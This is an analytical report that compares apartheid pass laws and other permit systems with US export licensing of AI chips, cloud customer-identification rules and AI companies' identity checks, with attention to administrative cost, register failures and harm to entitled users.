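# Pass laws and exit permits as precedents for licensing access to AI compute: administrative cost and evasion

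## Passes, exit permits and the AI rules compared with them

Pass laws, internal passports and exit permits require people to hold an official document before they may live in a place, work there or leave. Many states have had such rules, and a few left records good enough to show what they cost to administer, who was caught by mistake and how people evaded them. Governments have recently begun to write permission rules for the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI). The United States requires a licence to export the most capable AI chips to many countries, has extended that requirement to some chips that foreign companies only rent, and in June 2026 briefly ordered a company to keep all foreigners away from two of its AI models. The older permit systems offer some evidence of how such rules work in practice, but the comparison has serious limits, because they governed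 human beings and South Africa's, which supplies most of the record, was an instrument of racial domination.

Under South Africa's pass laws, a Black person needed an official's permission to be in a town or work there. A 1952 law required every African man over 16 to carry a "reference book" with his personal details and work history. People called it the dompas, roughly "stupid pass". Overcoming Apartheid's *Pass Laws*, part of a teaching archive at Michigan State University, traces the system from the slave economy of the Cape, through the gold and diamond mines, to its repeal in 1986. Officials used the pass to enforce influx control, the wider body of law that limited which Africans could enter, live and work in towns.

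An internal passport is an identity document that people need to live or travel within their own country. The Soviet Union introduced one at the end of 1932 and for about four decades withheld it from most collective-farm workers, who could not easily move to a city without it. France had a narrower scheme under a 1969 law, which required people with no fixed home to carry circulation papers. The Constitutional Council struck down the harshest part of the scheme in 2012.

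An exit permit is permission to leave a country. The state may grant it, as with Soviet exit visas, or an employer may, as was long the case for migrant workers in some Gulf countries. A country can require internal permits as well, so a Soviet citizen living in Moscow needed a residence permit to live there and an exit visa to travel abroad.

### Registration, licensing and customer identification

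Registration requires people to identify themselves to an authority, but the authority does not decide whether they may act. Licensing forbids people to act without prior permission, which the authority may refuse. Customer identification, which banks call "know your customer", requires a company to verify who its customers are.

Suppose a start-up wants to rent two thousand AI chips for a month to train a model. If the law only requires registration, the start-up files its name and begins work the same afternoon. If the law requires a licence, the start-up has to wait for a decision, and it may be refused or run out of money first. If the law requires customer identification, the start-up may never deal with the authority at all, because the company that owns the chips checks its identity documents and keeps a copy in case investigators ask.

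Only under licensing can the state refuse permission or keep applicants waiting for its answer. Customer identification moves the work, and many of the mistakes, to a private firm. Registration is usually the mildest of these, but a government that already holds a full register can add a licence requirement fairly cheaply.

Real schemes combine identification with other controls. South Africa's reference book identified its holder, recorded official permission to be in town, and needed an employer's signature, so employers did part of the checking. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) is mostly customer identification, but it also includes a duty to report the training of large AI models and a section on "special measures" against particular foreign persons or jurisdictions.

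Verifying customers under that proposal would involve a lot of administrative work. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, an American cloud provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses they connect from. It would then have to check these, using documents or another method, until it had "a reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would also need a written procedure for customers it could not verify, saying when to refuse them, when to give them access under monitoring and when to close their accounts. It would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

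Americans are exempt, but a provider can find out who is American only by asking every customer, and the proposal calls for due diligence on anyone who claims to be American. A rule about foreigners therefore affects every customer, including those it exempts. In this report, an entitled user is someone whom the rules are meant to allow but who may still be delayed, refused or punished.

### Chips, cloud computing and finished models

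Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. People can access it by buying chips, by renting time on chips in somebody else's data centre (cloud computing), or by typing requests into a service that runs a finished model for them.

Sellers need an export licence from the US government to send advanced AI chips to China and many other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the list has included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand since 19 November 2026. The same November rule also covers cloud computing. It requires a licence for chips sent anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. For finished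 models, the closest equivalent to a government licence was an order of June 2026 that lasted less than three weeks. The companies' own identity checks now largely determine who can use the models.

Chip licensing differs from registration because officials have discretion to grant or refuse a licence. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) records that in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, opened the way for licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. BIS had previously been set to refuse licences for these sales.

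The cloud rule is newer. Until November, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could lawfully rent the same chip in a third country and use it over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap in the chip controls to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS held that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations. BIS repeated the view in 2014. When it announced the new rule, BIS (2026) said the purpose was to close this gap.

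The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI computing, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A cluster of that size is large for a university but small for a leading AI company. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold merely by spreading a customer across several buildings.

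Formally, the November rule still licenses the movement of chips, and the rental contract needs no permit of its own, but operators cannot comply without finding out who ultimately owns each large customer. If an operator that already has the chips later starts serving a Chinese-owned customer above the threshold, that change of use requires a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November to obtain one. The 2024 customer-identification proposal was still a proposal in March 2025, but the November rule pushes the larger data centres towards much the same checks.

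Restrictions on finished models have once sorted individual people by nationality. On 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that the US government had told it to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that it covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic shut both models off for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to tell one nationality from another. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggested that other developers consider whether they needed controls for establishing a user's nationality. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable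 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

The November rule, however, removed the export classification for model weights, the files of trained parameters that make up a model, which a January 2025 rule had created. State law does not replace that classification. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier-AI statutes of California, New York and Illinois as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These are duties on developers and do not determine who may use a model.

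The companies have also built their own checks. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about the end of anonymous AI use, reports that OpenAI guesses users' ages from their behaviour. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor is an entitled user in the sense above, but has to upload an identity document and a live selfie to regain full access. OpenAI also requires identity documents from organisations that connect their own software to its models.

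### What the pass laws were for

The pass laws policed Africans in towns and secured cheap labour for white employers. The sociologist Michael Savage, in *Pass Laws and the Disorganization and Reorganization of the African Population*, calls the first need "exclusionary" and the second "inclusionary", and treats the history of the laws as an uneasy balance between them. The earliest passes he describes date from 1760, when slaves at the Cape had to carry written authority to travel between town and country. Until about 1950 officials used the laws mainly to steer workers to the white farms and industries that wanted them. After 1950 the emphasis shifted to removing Africans from "white" areas and containing them in the Bantustans, the rural territories the state set aside for them.

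Civilian clerks administered these controls. *Bureaucracy and Race* (Evans 1997) studies the Department of Native Affairs, whose network of labour bureaus distributed African workers across the economy by controlling where they could go. Evans argues that this kind of administration made coercion routine and was surprisingly effective at getting people to comply.

Much of the harm in the South African record was intended. When an official expelled a man from Johannesburg because he had no permission to be there, and the man lost his job and his home, the system had worked as intended. Counting that expulsion as an error, and then asking how often a chip-licensing office might make the same error, would misrepresent what the pass office was doing. It would also be a kind of whitewash, because it suggests that better clerks would have put things right, when they would have made matters worse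 for most people. Savage describes a reform programme of this kind after the 1976 uprising. Its official aim was to make influx control tighter and more efficient, with some added privileges for a select group of town dwellers.

Harm can fairly count as administrative failure when the state's own rules did not call for it. Overcoming Apartheid has an interview with a Mr V. Qunta of Langa, in Cape Town, whose pass was in order. A policeman crumpled it, threw it back and dragged him to the van. By the letter of the law, Qunta was an entitled user and the arrest was wrong. But a state that wants a population to feel watched may not much mind when its police behave like this. Officials also disagreed about what they wanted. Evans relies on the historian Deborah Posel's finding that the government had no worked-out grand plan in 1948 and that its controls on urban labour developed unevenly and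 succeeded only in part. Separating intended from accidental harm will therefore sometimes be a matter of judgement.

The double purpose also makes the evidence on evasion harder to interpret. According to census figures that Savage collects, the number of Africans living in towns rose from 508,000 in 1911 to 6.4 million in 1980, many with permission and many without. The pass laws seem to have failed badly if the aim was to keep Africans out, but this is much less clear if the aim was cheap labour, since a worker whom the police could remove at any time was in a poor position to ask for higher wages. Chip controls also have conflicting purposes, which are to deny compute to rivals and to sell it to everyone else. But a chip that reaches a forbidden buyer clearly undermines the first aim, so a count of smuggled chips is to that extent easier to interpret than a count of people without passes.

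### What a precedent can show

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of compute rules with pass laws or internal passports, so each part of the comparison needs its own justification.

The most transferable lesson from this history is that somebody will sell a document if it is worth money to people who cannot get it lawfully, and if it can pass from hand to hand or a badly paid clerk can issue it. This mechanism does not depend on race or on South Africa. One can check whether the same conditions hold for a cloud account or an export licence, and the mechanism carries over only where they do.

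A precedent can also show whether a system produced hundreds of cases a year or hundreds of thousands, but rarely anything more precise. Savage, whose total of over 17 million pass-law prosecutions is among the best-known figures in the field, advises readers to treat official South African statistics as "flawed orders of magnitude". The government never settled which laws were pass laws, because no official definition of a pass existed and an Act of the 1950s had abolished passes in name. The prosecution figures also omit people whom officials ordered out of a town without charge. The minutes of a 1974 meeting in Pretoria record senior officials agreeing to "colour" some of the statistics to give a better impression. The population figures are no more reliable. Savage reports a belief that the 1970 census missed about half the people of Soweto, which makes any rate per head doubtful.

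One risk is that a government will use a law for something other than its original purpose, as South Africa did with a 1972 Act for deporting foreigners, of a kind that most states have. After the government declared Transkei, one of the Bantustans, an independent country, it could treat people it classed as Transkeian as foreigners. In 1981 it used the Act to deport 3,666 of them from Cape Town without recourse to a court. The June 2026 order to Anthropic faintly resembles this because officials applied export law, which most people associate with shipments of goods, to people by nationality. But losing a software service for eighteen days is not comparable to losing one's home, and the government withdrew the order. The South African case is still a reason to ask what else the wording of any compute rule would permit.

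This comparison is not a forecast, because the two systems differ in whom they affect and what is at stake. The reference book applied to every African man over 16, and later to women as well, whereas the November rule is triggered by customers who use the equivalent of about 760 top-end chips. A man without a pass might have to break the law to feed his family, and would take risks that few companies would take for a cheaper training run. The people who carried passes could not vote for the parliament that imposed them, while data-centre operators have lawyers and trade associations, and can submit objections to the November rule until 19 January 2027.

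## Enrolment: building a register and keeping it current

Before officials can check anybody's papers, someone has to issue them and record who holds them. South Africa tried to do this for every African adult in the 1950s, through an office in Pretoria called the Central Reference Bureau. *Biometric State* (2014), by the historian Keith Breckenridge, traces this largely failed attempt through the files of the Department of Native Affairs. Officials issued the pass books quickly where employers lined up their workers. But every book created further work for the clerks in Pretoria, which the planners had hardly considered, and within three years the Bureau was too far behind to catch up.

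### The plan of 1950

A. J. Turton, an official in the department since 1928, wrote the plan on 17 October 1950, two days after Hendrik Verwoerd became Minister of Native Affairs. He proposed replacing the existing contracts, tax receipts and paper passes with an identity card and a "personal file", a booklet that became the reference book. The booklet would contain the holder's permissions to enter a town and look for work, a record of medical examinations, employers' names and addresses, and tax receipts. A year later Verwoerd convened a committee to reduce the 28 documents and forms that Africans had to complete and carry, and the committee adopted Turton's plan.

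Turton argued mainly from cost. Officials were issuing two million identity documents and tax receipts a year, and he promised "a great saving of staff" once a single booklet replaced them all. He also expected a central bureau to trace offenders and tax defaulters far more cheaply. Breckenridge thinks the focus on savings made the plan very hard to resist, since a thrifty minister could approve, as an economy measure, a system for controlling the whole African population.

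The new system saved work partly by recording less. Under the older system, officials registered a written contract of service, and only if the worker agreed to its terms. Turton dropped the contract because he considered it outmoded. In July 1953 Eric Havemann, who managed native affairs for the city of Durban, objected that his office handled 200 to 300 complaints a month from African workers about employers who had broken their contracts, and that the registered terms made these complaints easy to settle. L. J. Lemmer, the Bureau's chief clerk, replied that the savings in labour and inconvenience outweighed the loss. He added that Africans had asked for the change, a claim Breckenridge calls a lie.

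The committee's one condition was that officials find a way to laminate the identity card so that nobody could alter it. In January 1952 the South African Bureau of Standards tested two post-war plastics with boiling water, heat, steam and chemical solvents. The plastics survived the water and heat, and the solvents dissolved the paper along with its cover, so a forger would presumably have destroyed the card in trying to open it. Breckenridge's earlier *From Hubris to Chaos* (2002) suggests that the card may have been the world's first laminated identity document. About three years after the tests, a member of the Bureau's staff took a card apart with steam, and the department gave up lamination.

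Turton's memorandum mentioned fingerprints only in its last paragraph. Without them, he noted, anyone who found his card inconvenient could destroy it and get another under a new number. Officials had proposed and rejected universal fingerprinting in every previous decade, and it now came in as a minor part of a scheme to save money.

The design depended on classifying every set of fingerprints by pattern and filing it accordingly. A photograph lets a policeman check that a book belongs to the man in front of him, but it doesn't tell a clerk in Pretoria whether the same man already has another book under a different name. To find that out, the clerk has to search the existing prints for a match, which is practical only if they are already sorted.

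### Issuing the books

Mobile teams began work in March 1953, using what the department called the "factory system". They went to large government and industrial employers around Pretoria and on the Witwatersrand, the mining and manufacturing belt around Johannesburg, and registered workers on the spot. Some firms paid for the photographs. The Chamber of Mines feared protests and at first kept the teams out of its compounds. By the end of October about 400,000 workers outside the mines had books. In the best month twelve teams registered 80,000 people, though Breckenridge dates this peak to July 1953 in one passage and to July 1954 in another.

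The early results delighted the department. Police officers no longer had to work out which of many papers a man needed, or question him about them. Tax receipts also rose, because workers could not lawfully work without registering, and could not complete their registration until they had paid any outstanding tax. Between March and October 1953, tax receipts in the districts that had received books were some £300,000 higher than in the previous year. Werner Eiselen, the department's most senior civil servant, told colleagues that the extra revenue had already more than covered the cost, and that they were getting "a good and sound mechanism without any cost".

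Eiselen's accounting was too generous. Africans paid the extra £300,000 because they would otherwise lose the right to work, so the figure is good evidence of how the books worked as a means of collecting tax but very little evidence of what they cost to run. Some of it must have been arrears, which the state could collect only once from each person. A later director reported an extra half a million pounds in each year of operation, but the teams kept reaching new districts, and presumably new arrears. Eiselen was also speaking in October 1953, when most of the filing had yet to be done.

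Registration slowed when the teams left the factories. They had to advertise their routes well in advance and travel on bad roads through the summer rains. Magistrates and farmers had overstated the number of eligible men in their districts, and many of the men they had counted were migrants who already had a book from the Witwatersrand. Teams often sat idle. By the end of February 1955 fourteen teams were registering 61,000 people a month, or about 4,400 per team, down from nearly 6,700 at the peak.

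After two years the department had registered 1.3 million men out of an estimated 2.5 million, and had not started on women. Turton had told Verwoerd that he could distribute all the books in nine months. Verwoerd doubted this and allowed eighteen. In April 1955 he complained that registering the men alone would take more than three years. The people who were easiest to enrol had come first. A team could process a brickworks in an afternoon, and at that pace the original estimate may have looked reasonable.

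### The staffing sum

Lemmer had identified part of the fingerprint problem in a memorandum of June 1952, nine months before the first book appeared. He wrote that nobody could reliably complete more than "30 fingerprints per day", which presumably means 30 full sets. He estimated that the Bureau would need 66 experts to keep up with Africans reaching the age of 16, and at least ten more to give evidence in court and investigate deserters, false documents and impersonation. His estimate omitted Africans already over 16, about 2.5 million men and a similar number of women. Breckenridge finds no sign that Turton, Eiselen or Verwoerd noticed this.

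Assuming 250 working days a year, an expert who handles 30 sets a day can handle 7,500 a year. At that rate, five million adults would take one expert about 667 years. To finish in five years, the department would have needed about 133 experts in addition to the 76 or more whom Lemmer had already asked for. In a month with 80,000 registrations, it would have needed 128 experts to keep the backlog from growing.

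Even this is probably too low. At 7,500 sets each, Lemmer's 66 experts would have processed 495,000 sets a year, which is a tenth of the adult population and surely far more than the number of people who turned 16 each year. Perhaps he expected several experts to handle each set.

The Bureau's actual performance supports this. By the middle of 1955 it had 130 officials working on fingerprints and could classify about 1,000 sets a day, fewer than eight per official. At its stated capacity of 300,000 sets a year, five million adults would have taken nearly 17 years, or about 2,200 staff-years. This comparison is rough because 31 of the staff had less than a year's service and some of the others may have had different duties.

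Hiring didn't solve the problem. The Bureau could not find trained experts, so it took on novices, who needed six months to learn the basics and a year before they could do a useful amount of work. The work was tedious and badly paid, and only 12 of the 96 trainees hired in 1954 stayed. By March 1955 the Bureau had collected more than 1.2 million sets of prints and classified 300,000 of them. Field teams were sending in over 700,000 new sets a year, so the backlog was growing by more than 400,000 a year.

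In April 1955, Verwoerd wrote that "the fingerprint project seems totally worthless", which his officials would not yet admit, and noted that it cost a great deal. Two days later he ordered the department to keep issuing books without waiting for the fingerprints, because waiting would make distribution impossibly slow.

As a partial substitute for classifying fingerprints, the Bureau gave each person a permanent identity number from March 1954 and filed the unclassified prints under that number. A clerk who knew a man's number could find his file, but a man who applied again under another name received another number. In October 1955 the director admitted that some people had received as many as nine books. South Africa began seriously to automate its fingerprint records only in the 1980s. In the late 1990s the collection in Pretoria held about 40 million sets, of which an estimated four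 to five million were duplicates.

### Records that went out of date

A register of movements and tax payments needs an update whenever somebody moves or pays. In May 1954 C. A. Heald, Turton's immediate superior, visited the Bureau and found the tax and movement records at least a month behind. He blamed a hiring freeze, which had left two supervisor posts and eight assistant posts empty. By July the district offices were returning some 80,000 registration cards a month, more than the number of books the teams were issuing. During three weeks in August the clerks also had to supply tax details for 17,000 court writs.

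Lost, stolen and abandoned books added about 3,000 requests a month for duplicates. With roughly a million books in circulation, that meant about one holder in 28 needed a replacement each year. Duplicates took longer than new registrations because a clerk first had to check each request against the original application. Turton asked for the tax and movement section to grow from 35 clerks to 67, but he had won approval for the Bureau by promising to save staff, which weakened his case.

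By December 1955 the tax and movement records were nine months in arrears. Out-of-date records hurt some people who were entitled to benefits or a vote under the state's own rules. Breckenridge reports that the Bureau's records for determining benefits for miners with silicosis, a disabling and often fatal lung disease, were similarly behind. This harm was an administrative failure, since nobody designed the pass laws to keep sick miners from their benefits. The Bureau also could not establish accurately which Africans had paid their tax and could therefore vote for the handful of senators who nominally represented them.

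The police also lost patience with the Reference Bureau. In 1959 a Captain Jooste of the Criminal Bureau said the Reference Bureau had helped at first, but queries had since overwhelmed it and it could not even help to find deserters. Police headquarters repeatedly told officers to stop asking it to trace missing suspects.

Historians disagree about what this failure means. Evans's study of the department stresses how effectively its routines secured compliance, and he suggested that the labour bureaus gave the police sophisticated surveillance of the state's opponents. Breckenridge replies that most writers on the period have believed the state's publicity. His evidence about the register is very strong because it comes from the officials who ran it, who had good reason to make it sound better than it was.

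But Evans's point about compliance still largely holds. A policeman in the street could check the book and make an arrest for a missing permission, whatever the state of the files in Pretoria. Farm workers whose books were stamped "Farm Labour Tenant" could not leave for other work without their employer's written consent. Breckenridge himself concludes that the system tilted the labour market massively towards employers. He also suggests that the Bureau's collapse drove Verwoerd to adopt the Bantustan policy of 1959, to hand the problem of control to subordinate governments. This is more speculative, since it rests largely on the timing and on Verwoerd's love of systems.

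### Customer identification for cloud computing

Software now compares faces and documents in seconds, so Lemmer's limit of 30 a day has no direct equivalent for a cloud company. It still matters whom a rule would enrol and which facts about them someone would have to keep up to date. The U.S. Department of Commerce's January 2024 proposal was ambitious on both counts. It would have required every American cloud provider to build its own register of foreign customers.

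The proposal sets no minimum size. It covers any service that supplies processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software, and it expressly includes free trials. A provider may adapt its procedures to its size and risks, but a foreign student who wants a trial account to host a small website still has to give a name, an address and other required details before the account opens.

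Companies are harder to enrol than individuals because the provider must also identify their "beneficial owners", the people who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25 percent of it. At most four people can meet the ownership test, but any number can meet the control test. The exemption for Americans applies only if the customer and all its beneficial owners are American, so an Ohio software firm with a foreign investor who holds 30 percent would fall under the rule.

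The definition of an American is also unusual. It includes citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under American law, but also anybody located in the United States, so a French engineer working in Boston counts as American. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, by contrast, covered foreigners inside the country. So even if the 2024 proposal had been in force and AI companies had kept the same records, they would not have known whom to cut off. A register usually records what its designers wanted to know, which may not be what a later rule requires.

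Software could automatically log the internet address, date and time of each access by a foreign customer, at almost no cost to providers. Ownership records would be harder to keep current, as with the movement records in Pretoria. Providers would have to require customers to report new beneficial owners, and would have to check periodically that the details were still accurate. A start-up can acquire a new large shareholder every time it raises money, and may forget to report it or choose not to. An American provider would also have to ensure that foreign resellers of its computing capacity ran their own identification programmes, and would then depend on their checks of customers it never deals with.

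The proposal leaves providers to decide what redress to offer customers who fail verification. It also includes a separate duty to report the training of large AI models. A model counts if it could aid malicious cyber activity and meets technical conditions that Commerce would publish in later interpretive rules. Commerce could therefore keep up with the technology, but also widen the duty, without rewriting the regulation.

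The proposal was still unfinished in March 2025. It rested on two executive orders, and President Trump had revoked one of them, Executive Order 14110 on AI, that January. *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, a U.S. House bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer dated 11 January 2026, would give Commerce 180 days after enactment to write rules that make cloud providers verify their foreign customers. This suggests that such rules were not yet in force, since Congress would hardly need to order them otherwise.

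The bill's title refers to foreign entities that train AI models in American data centres, but its operative clauses never mention training. Providers would verify all foreign customers, again without a minimum size. If a user had links to a "specified foreign entity", a category taken from the tax code, the provider would pass the verification to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency. If Commerce determined that a customer from such an entity was using the service for malicious cyber activity, it would have to bar that customer.

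The bill would require Commerce to tell Congress each year, for about five years, what percentage of cloud customers were specified foreign entities, what percentage of those had malicious intent, and how it had identified them. Congress could then see whether the checks were finding anything. The South African department never reported the equivalent for its fingerprints until Verwoerd asked. The bill would also require Commerce and the cybersecurity agency to study a "pre-screening mechanism" to keep such entities from using the cloud maliciously. Depending on its design, the mechanism could turn customer identification into something close to licensing.

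### The case for checking only very large customers

The first detailed proposal for customer checks on AI computing was narrower than either of these texts. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checks only above a high threshold of compute. They focused on frontier AI, the most capable general models, which might have dangerous abilities. Training such a model takes far more compute than most customers ever rent, so a high threshold could cover frontier developers and exempt nearly everyone else.

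The threshold would be a total number of computing operations. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out the most operations a customer could have performed. For example, a customer who rents 500 H100 chips for 30 days could perform at most about 500 × 989 trillion operations per second × 2.6 million seconds, or 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. No one has to inspect the customer's data or ask what the model is for.

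Egan and Heim also argue that the cloud suits this kind of control better than chip exports do. A government cannot recall a chip once it has gone abroad, and many small purchases can add up to a large cluster. A cloud provider can limit rented compute or turn it off at any time. This should help entitled users, because the provider can let a small customer start at once and ask questions only if usage climbs. Egan and Heim oppose a blanket ban on Chinese use of American cloud services, which they expect would cost American firms business while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere. They prefer to deny above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.

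The administrative case for a threshold is strong, and South Africa's experience supports it. If a provider's staff spent ten minutes on each of a million accounts, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 people working for a year. Spending 20 hours on each of the 500 largest customers would take 10,000 hours, or five people working for a year. These numbers are invented, and software would do much of the checking in the first case, but the smaller team could investigate who owns a company. It could also keep its records current, which Pretoria's clerks could not do for a million people.

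Customers can stay under a threshold by dividing a training run between several providers, so Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate, and they ask the government for guidance on how competing firms may share information without breaking antitrust law. The threshold also has to change over time. They cite an estimate that the compute used for training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and at anything like that pace a fixed threshold would soon cover developers it was not meant to cover. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers do more with less compute.

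The threshold of roughly 760 H100s in the November 2026 rule measures the power of the hardware, not the total work done on it. A Chinese-owned customer that rents 700 H100s for a year would seem to fall below the line, while one that rents 800 for a week would be above it, although the first uses about 45 times as much compute. Total operations are a better measure of what a customer might have trained, but hardware is easier to judge before a data centre opens, when an exporter needs to know whether it must apply for a licence.

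Egan and Heim's scheme covers only the compute used to develop models, not the compute used to run them. People who use a finished model through a company's website or API need only an account, and the companies have devised their own checks for these users.

### Identity checks for access to AI models

Anthropic changed its privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026, so that it could ask users for identity documents. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a spokesperson's assurance that the change concerned a small subset of users, whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, describes wider use, saying that users may see the request when they try to use "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and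 compliance reasons. Huxiu expected that people who ask the model to carry out complex tasks on their behalf would probably have to verify as well. An ordinary subscriber could not easily tell from these accounts whether to expect a check.

Anthropic says the check usually takes less than five minutes. Users present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. SC Media reports that the policy also covers a template of the user's facial geometry. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's system when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on this material.

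OpenAI's checks, as Huxiu describes them, differ in purpose. An adult whom the age-prediction system has mistaken for a minor sends a document and a selfie, and OpenAI learns only that the person is an adult. For organisations that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, one identity document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. The limit is meant to stop people from stockpiling accounts for resale, but it also blocks a freelancer with only one passport from verifying accounts for two clients in the same month.

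Any list of acceptable documents excludes some people who are entitled to pass. Anthropic rejects digital identity cards, photocopies and temporary paper documents, so a driver who has no passport and is waiting for a replacement licence cannot pass until it arrives. Blurred photographs and expired documents also cause failures. The company allows several attempts, then offers a form for requesting help. These problems mostly cause delays, which are short for most people.

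The more serious complaints came in October 2026 from people with Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) cited users who said Anthropic had blocked them immediately after they uploaded their passports. One was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who used the paid service for work. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. Another user said that his appeal had failed and that he could only use his account to export his old conversations.

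It is not clear that nationality was the reason. Anthropic had not commented, and Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that a Russian passport alone led to a ban. Some users with Chinese passports passed the same check, although Anthropic does not offer the service in China either. Another plausible explanation is that the accounts were created in an unsupported location, which Anthropic's help page lists as a ground for a ban. Somebody who opened an account in Moscow through a VPN, which disguises a user's location, and later moved to Tbilisi could lose it for that reason, with the identity check only prompting a review. The letter that a user in Georgia published mentioned "a large number of signals" but did not name the offence.

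According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), Anthropic's published rules exclude anyone who is physically in an unsupported country, companies registered there, those companies' employees wherever they work, and companies in which people or organisations from such countries hold a controlling stake. The rules do not exclude people by citizenship, so a Russian in Auckland may use the service if she works for a New Zealand firm, but not if she works remotely for a firm in Moscow.

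A passport cannot distinguish these two women, because it doesn't show where its holder lives or who employs her. A company that treats it as evidence of either will ban some entitled users and miss some people it means to exclude, such as a New Zealander employed by the Moscow firm. Better document scanning would not help. The company would need to ask users for proof of residence and employment, then update those users' records whenever they moved or changed jobs.

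## Checking papers: arrests, wrongful stops and public cost

Police could check reference books in the street no matter how far behind the clerks in Pretoria were with their filing, and they did so on a very large scale. Savage counts 17,252,146 prosecutions under the pass laws and influx control regulations between 1916 and 1981/2. There were about 40,400 in 1916 and 214,300 in 1948, the year the National Party came to power. The state started about 1,700 prosecutions a day on average in the second half of the 1960s, and the annual number peaked at 693,661 in 1967/8. By 1980/1 it had fallen to 171,435, lower than in 1941.

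### What the prosecution figures count

These figures count cases, so the same man could appear in them every year of his working life, though Savage sometimes writes as if 17 million Africans had each faced a charge. Prosecutions equalled 1.2 percent of the whole African population, children included, in 1921, 4.1 percent in 1970 and 1.2 percent again in 1980.

Savage compiled the series mainly from the police commissioner's annual reports and filled the gaps from yearbooks and answers in Parliament. From 1973, new administration boards, which ran African affairs in the "white" areas, also made arrests, and it is not always clear whether the national totals include them. It is also unclear how many people signed an admission of guilt and paid a fine at the police station without being counted. The figure for the last year is uncertain because Savage gives 206,000 in his text and 215,535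 in his tables.

The yearly totals also combine different numbers of offence categories, six in 1970/1 and only two in 1980/1. The categories in the series include the Masters and Servants laws, which punished workers for breaking their contracts and had little to do with who could be in town. A change in classification may therefore explain some of the fall, but hardly a drop of 460,000.

But the police also had other laws that served a similar purpose. Savage finds about 4.5 million prosecutions between 1920 and 1979 of Africans who could not produce a valid tax receipt, and another 4.3 million for trespass from 1934 on. The tax cases fell from 243,437 in 1967/8 to 23,402 in 1978/9 because the state had arranged for employers to deduct the tax from wages, which gave the police less reason to ask for receipts.

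Savage thinks something similar happened to the pass laws. Piet Koornhof, the minister responsible, suggested that higher fines were deterring people from entering "white" areas. Savage attributes the fall in prosecutions mostly to new methods of enforcement, and population figures partly support this. The African urban population grew 4.5 percent a year in the 1950s but only 2.3 percent in the 1970s, and the share of Africans living in the Bantustans rose from 39 percent in 1960 to 53 percent in 1980. If control had been weakening, towns would probably have grown faster as prosecutions fell.

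Much of the new control worked through housing. In the late 1960s the government froze the building of family homes for Africans in the towns and steered new housing into the Bantustans, from which workers commuted. Officials also moved some existing townships into the Bantustans by redrawing boundaries. In April 1977 they transferred KwaMashu, a Durban township of 200,000 people, to the Bantustan of KwaZulu this way.

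*Review Influx Control*, a survey of developments in 1983, describes rules that could keep families apart without a police stop. In January the board for the western side of Johannesburg ruled that contract workers would lose their jobs if their families joined them from the Bantustans. In May the Supreme Court confirmed that ten years with one employer gave a contract worker the right to live in town permanently, which would have helped an estimated 143,000 people immediately. Parliament responded in August with an amendment that let a worker's family join him only in approved housing, and only if they could prove that they had already been living with him before it took effect.

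The government announced that it would suspend influx control while it prepared to repeal the pass laws in 1986, but according to *New Pass Laws* the suspension did not cover trespass, for which the state had charged 87,555 people in 1985.

Greenberg, in *State Against the Market in South Africa*, argues instead that the state kept adding controls because workers kept evading the existing ones, and that each addition made the system more expensive and closer to breaking down. This is compatible with Savage's account of what was happening to African families, but it means that neither a rise nor a fall in prosecutions reliably shows how well the state was controlling movement.

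### Aid centres and mistaken stops

Estimating how often the police stopped the wrong people requires a review of the arrests. South Africa introduced such a review in the early 1970s, when it opened "aid centres" in the main urban areas. The police and the boards brought people arrested for pass offences to a centre, where officials looked into each case before deciding whether to prosecute. If a man turned out to have a valid book but had not been carrying it, the court at the centre discharged him.

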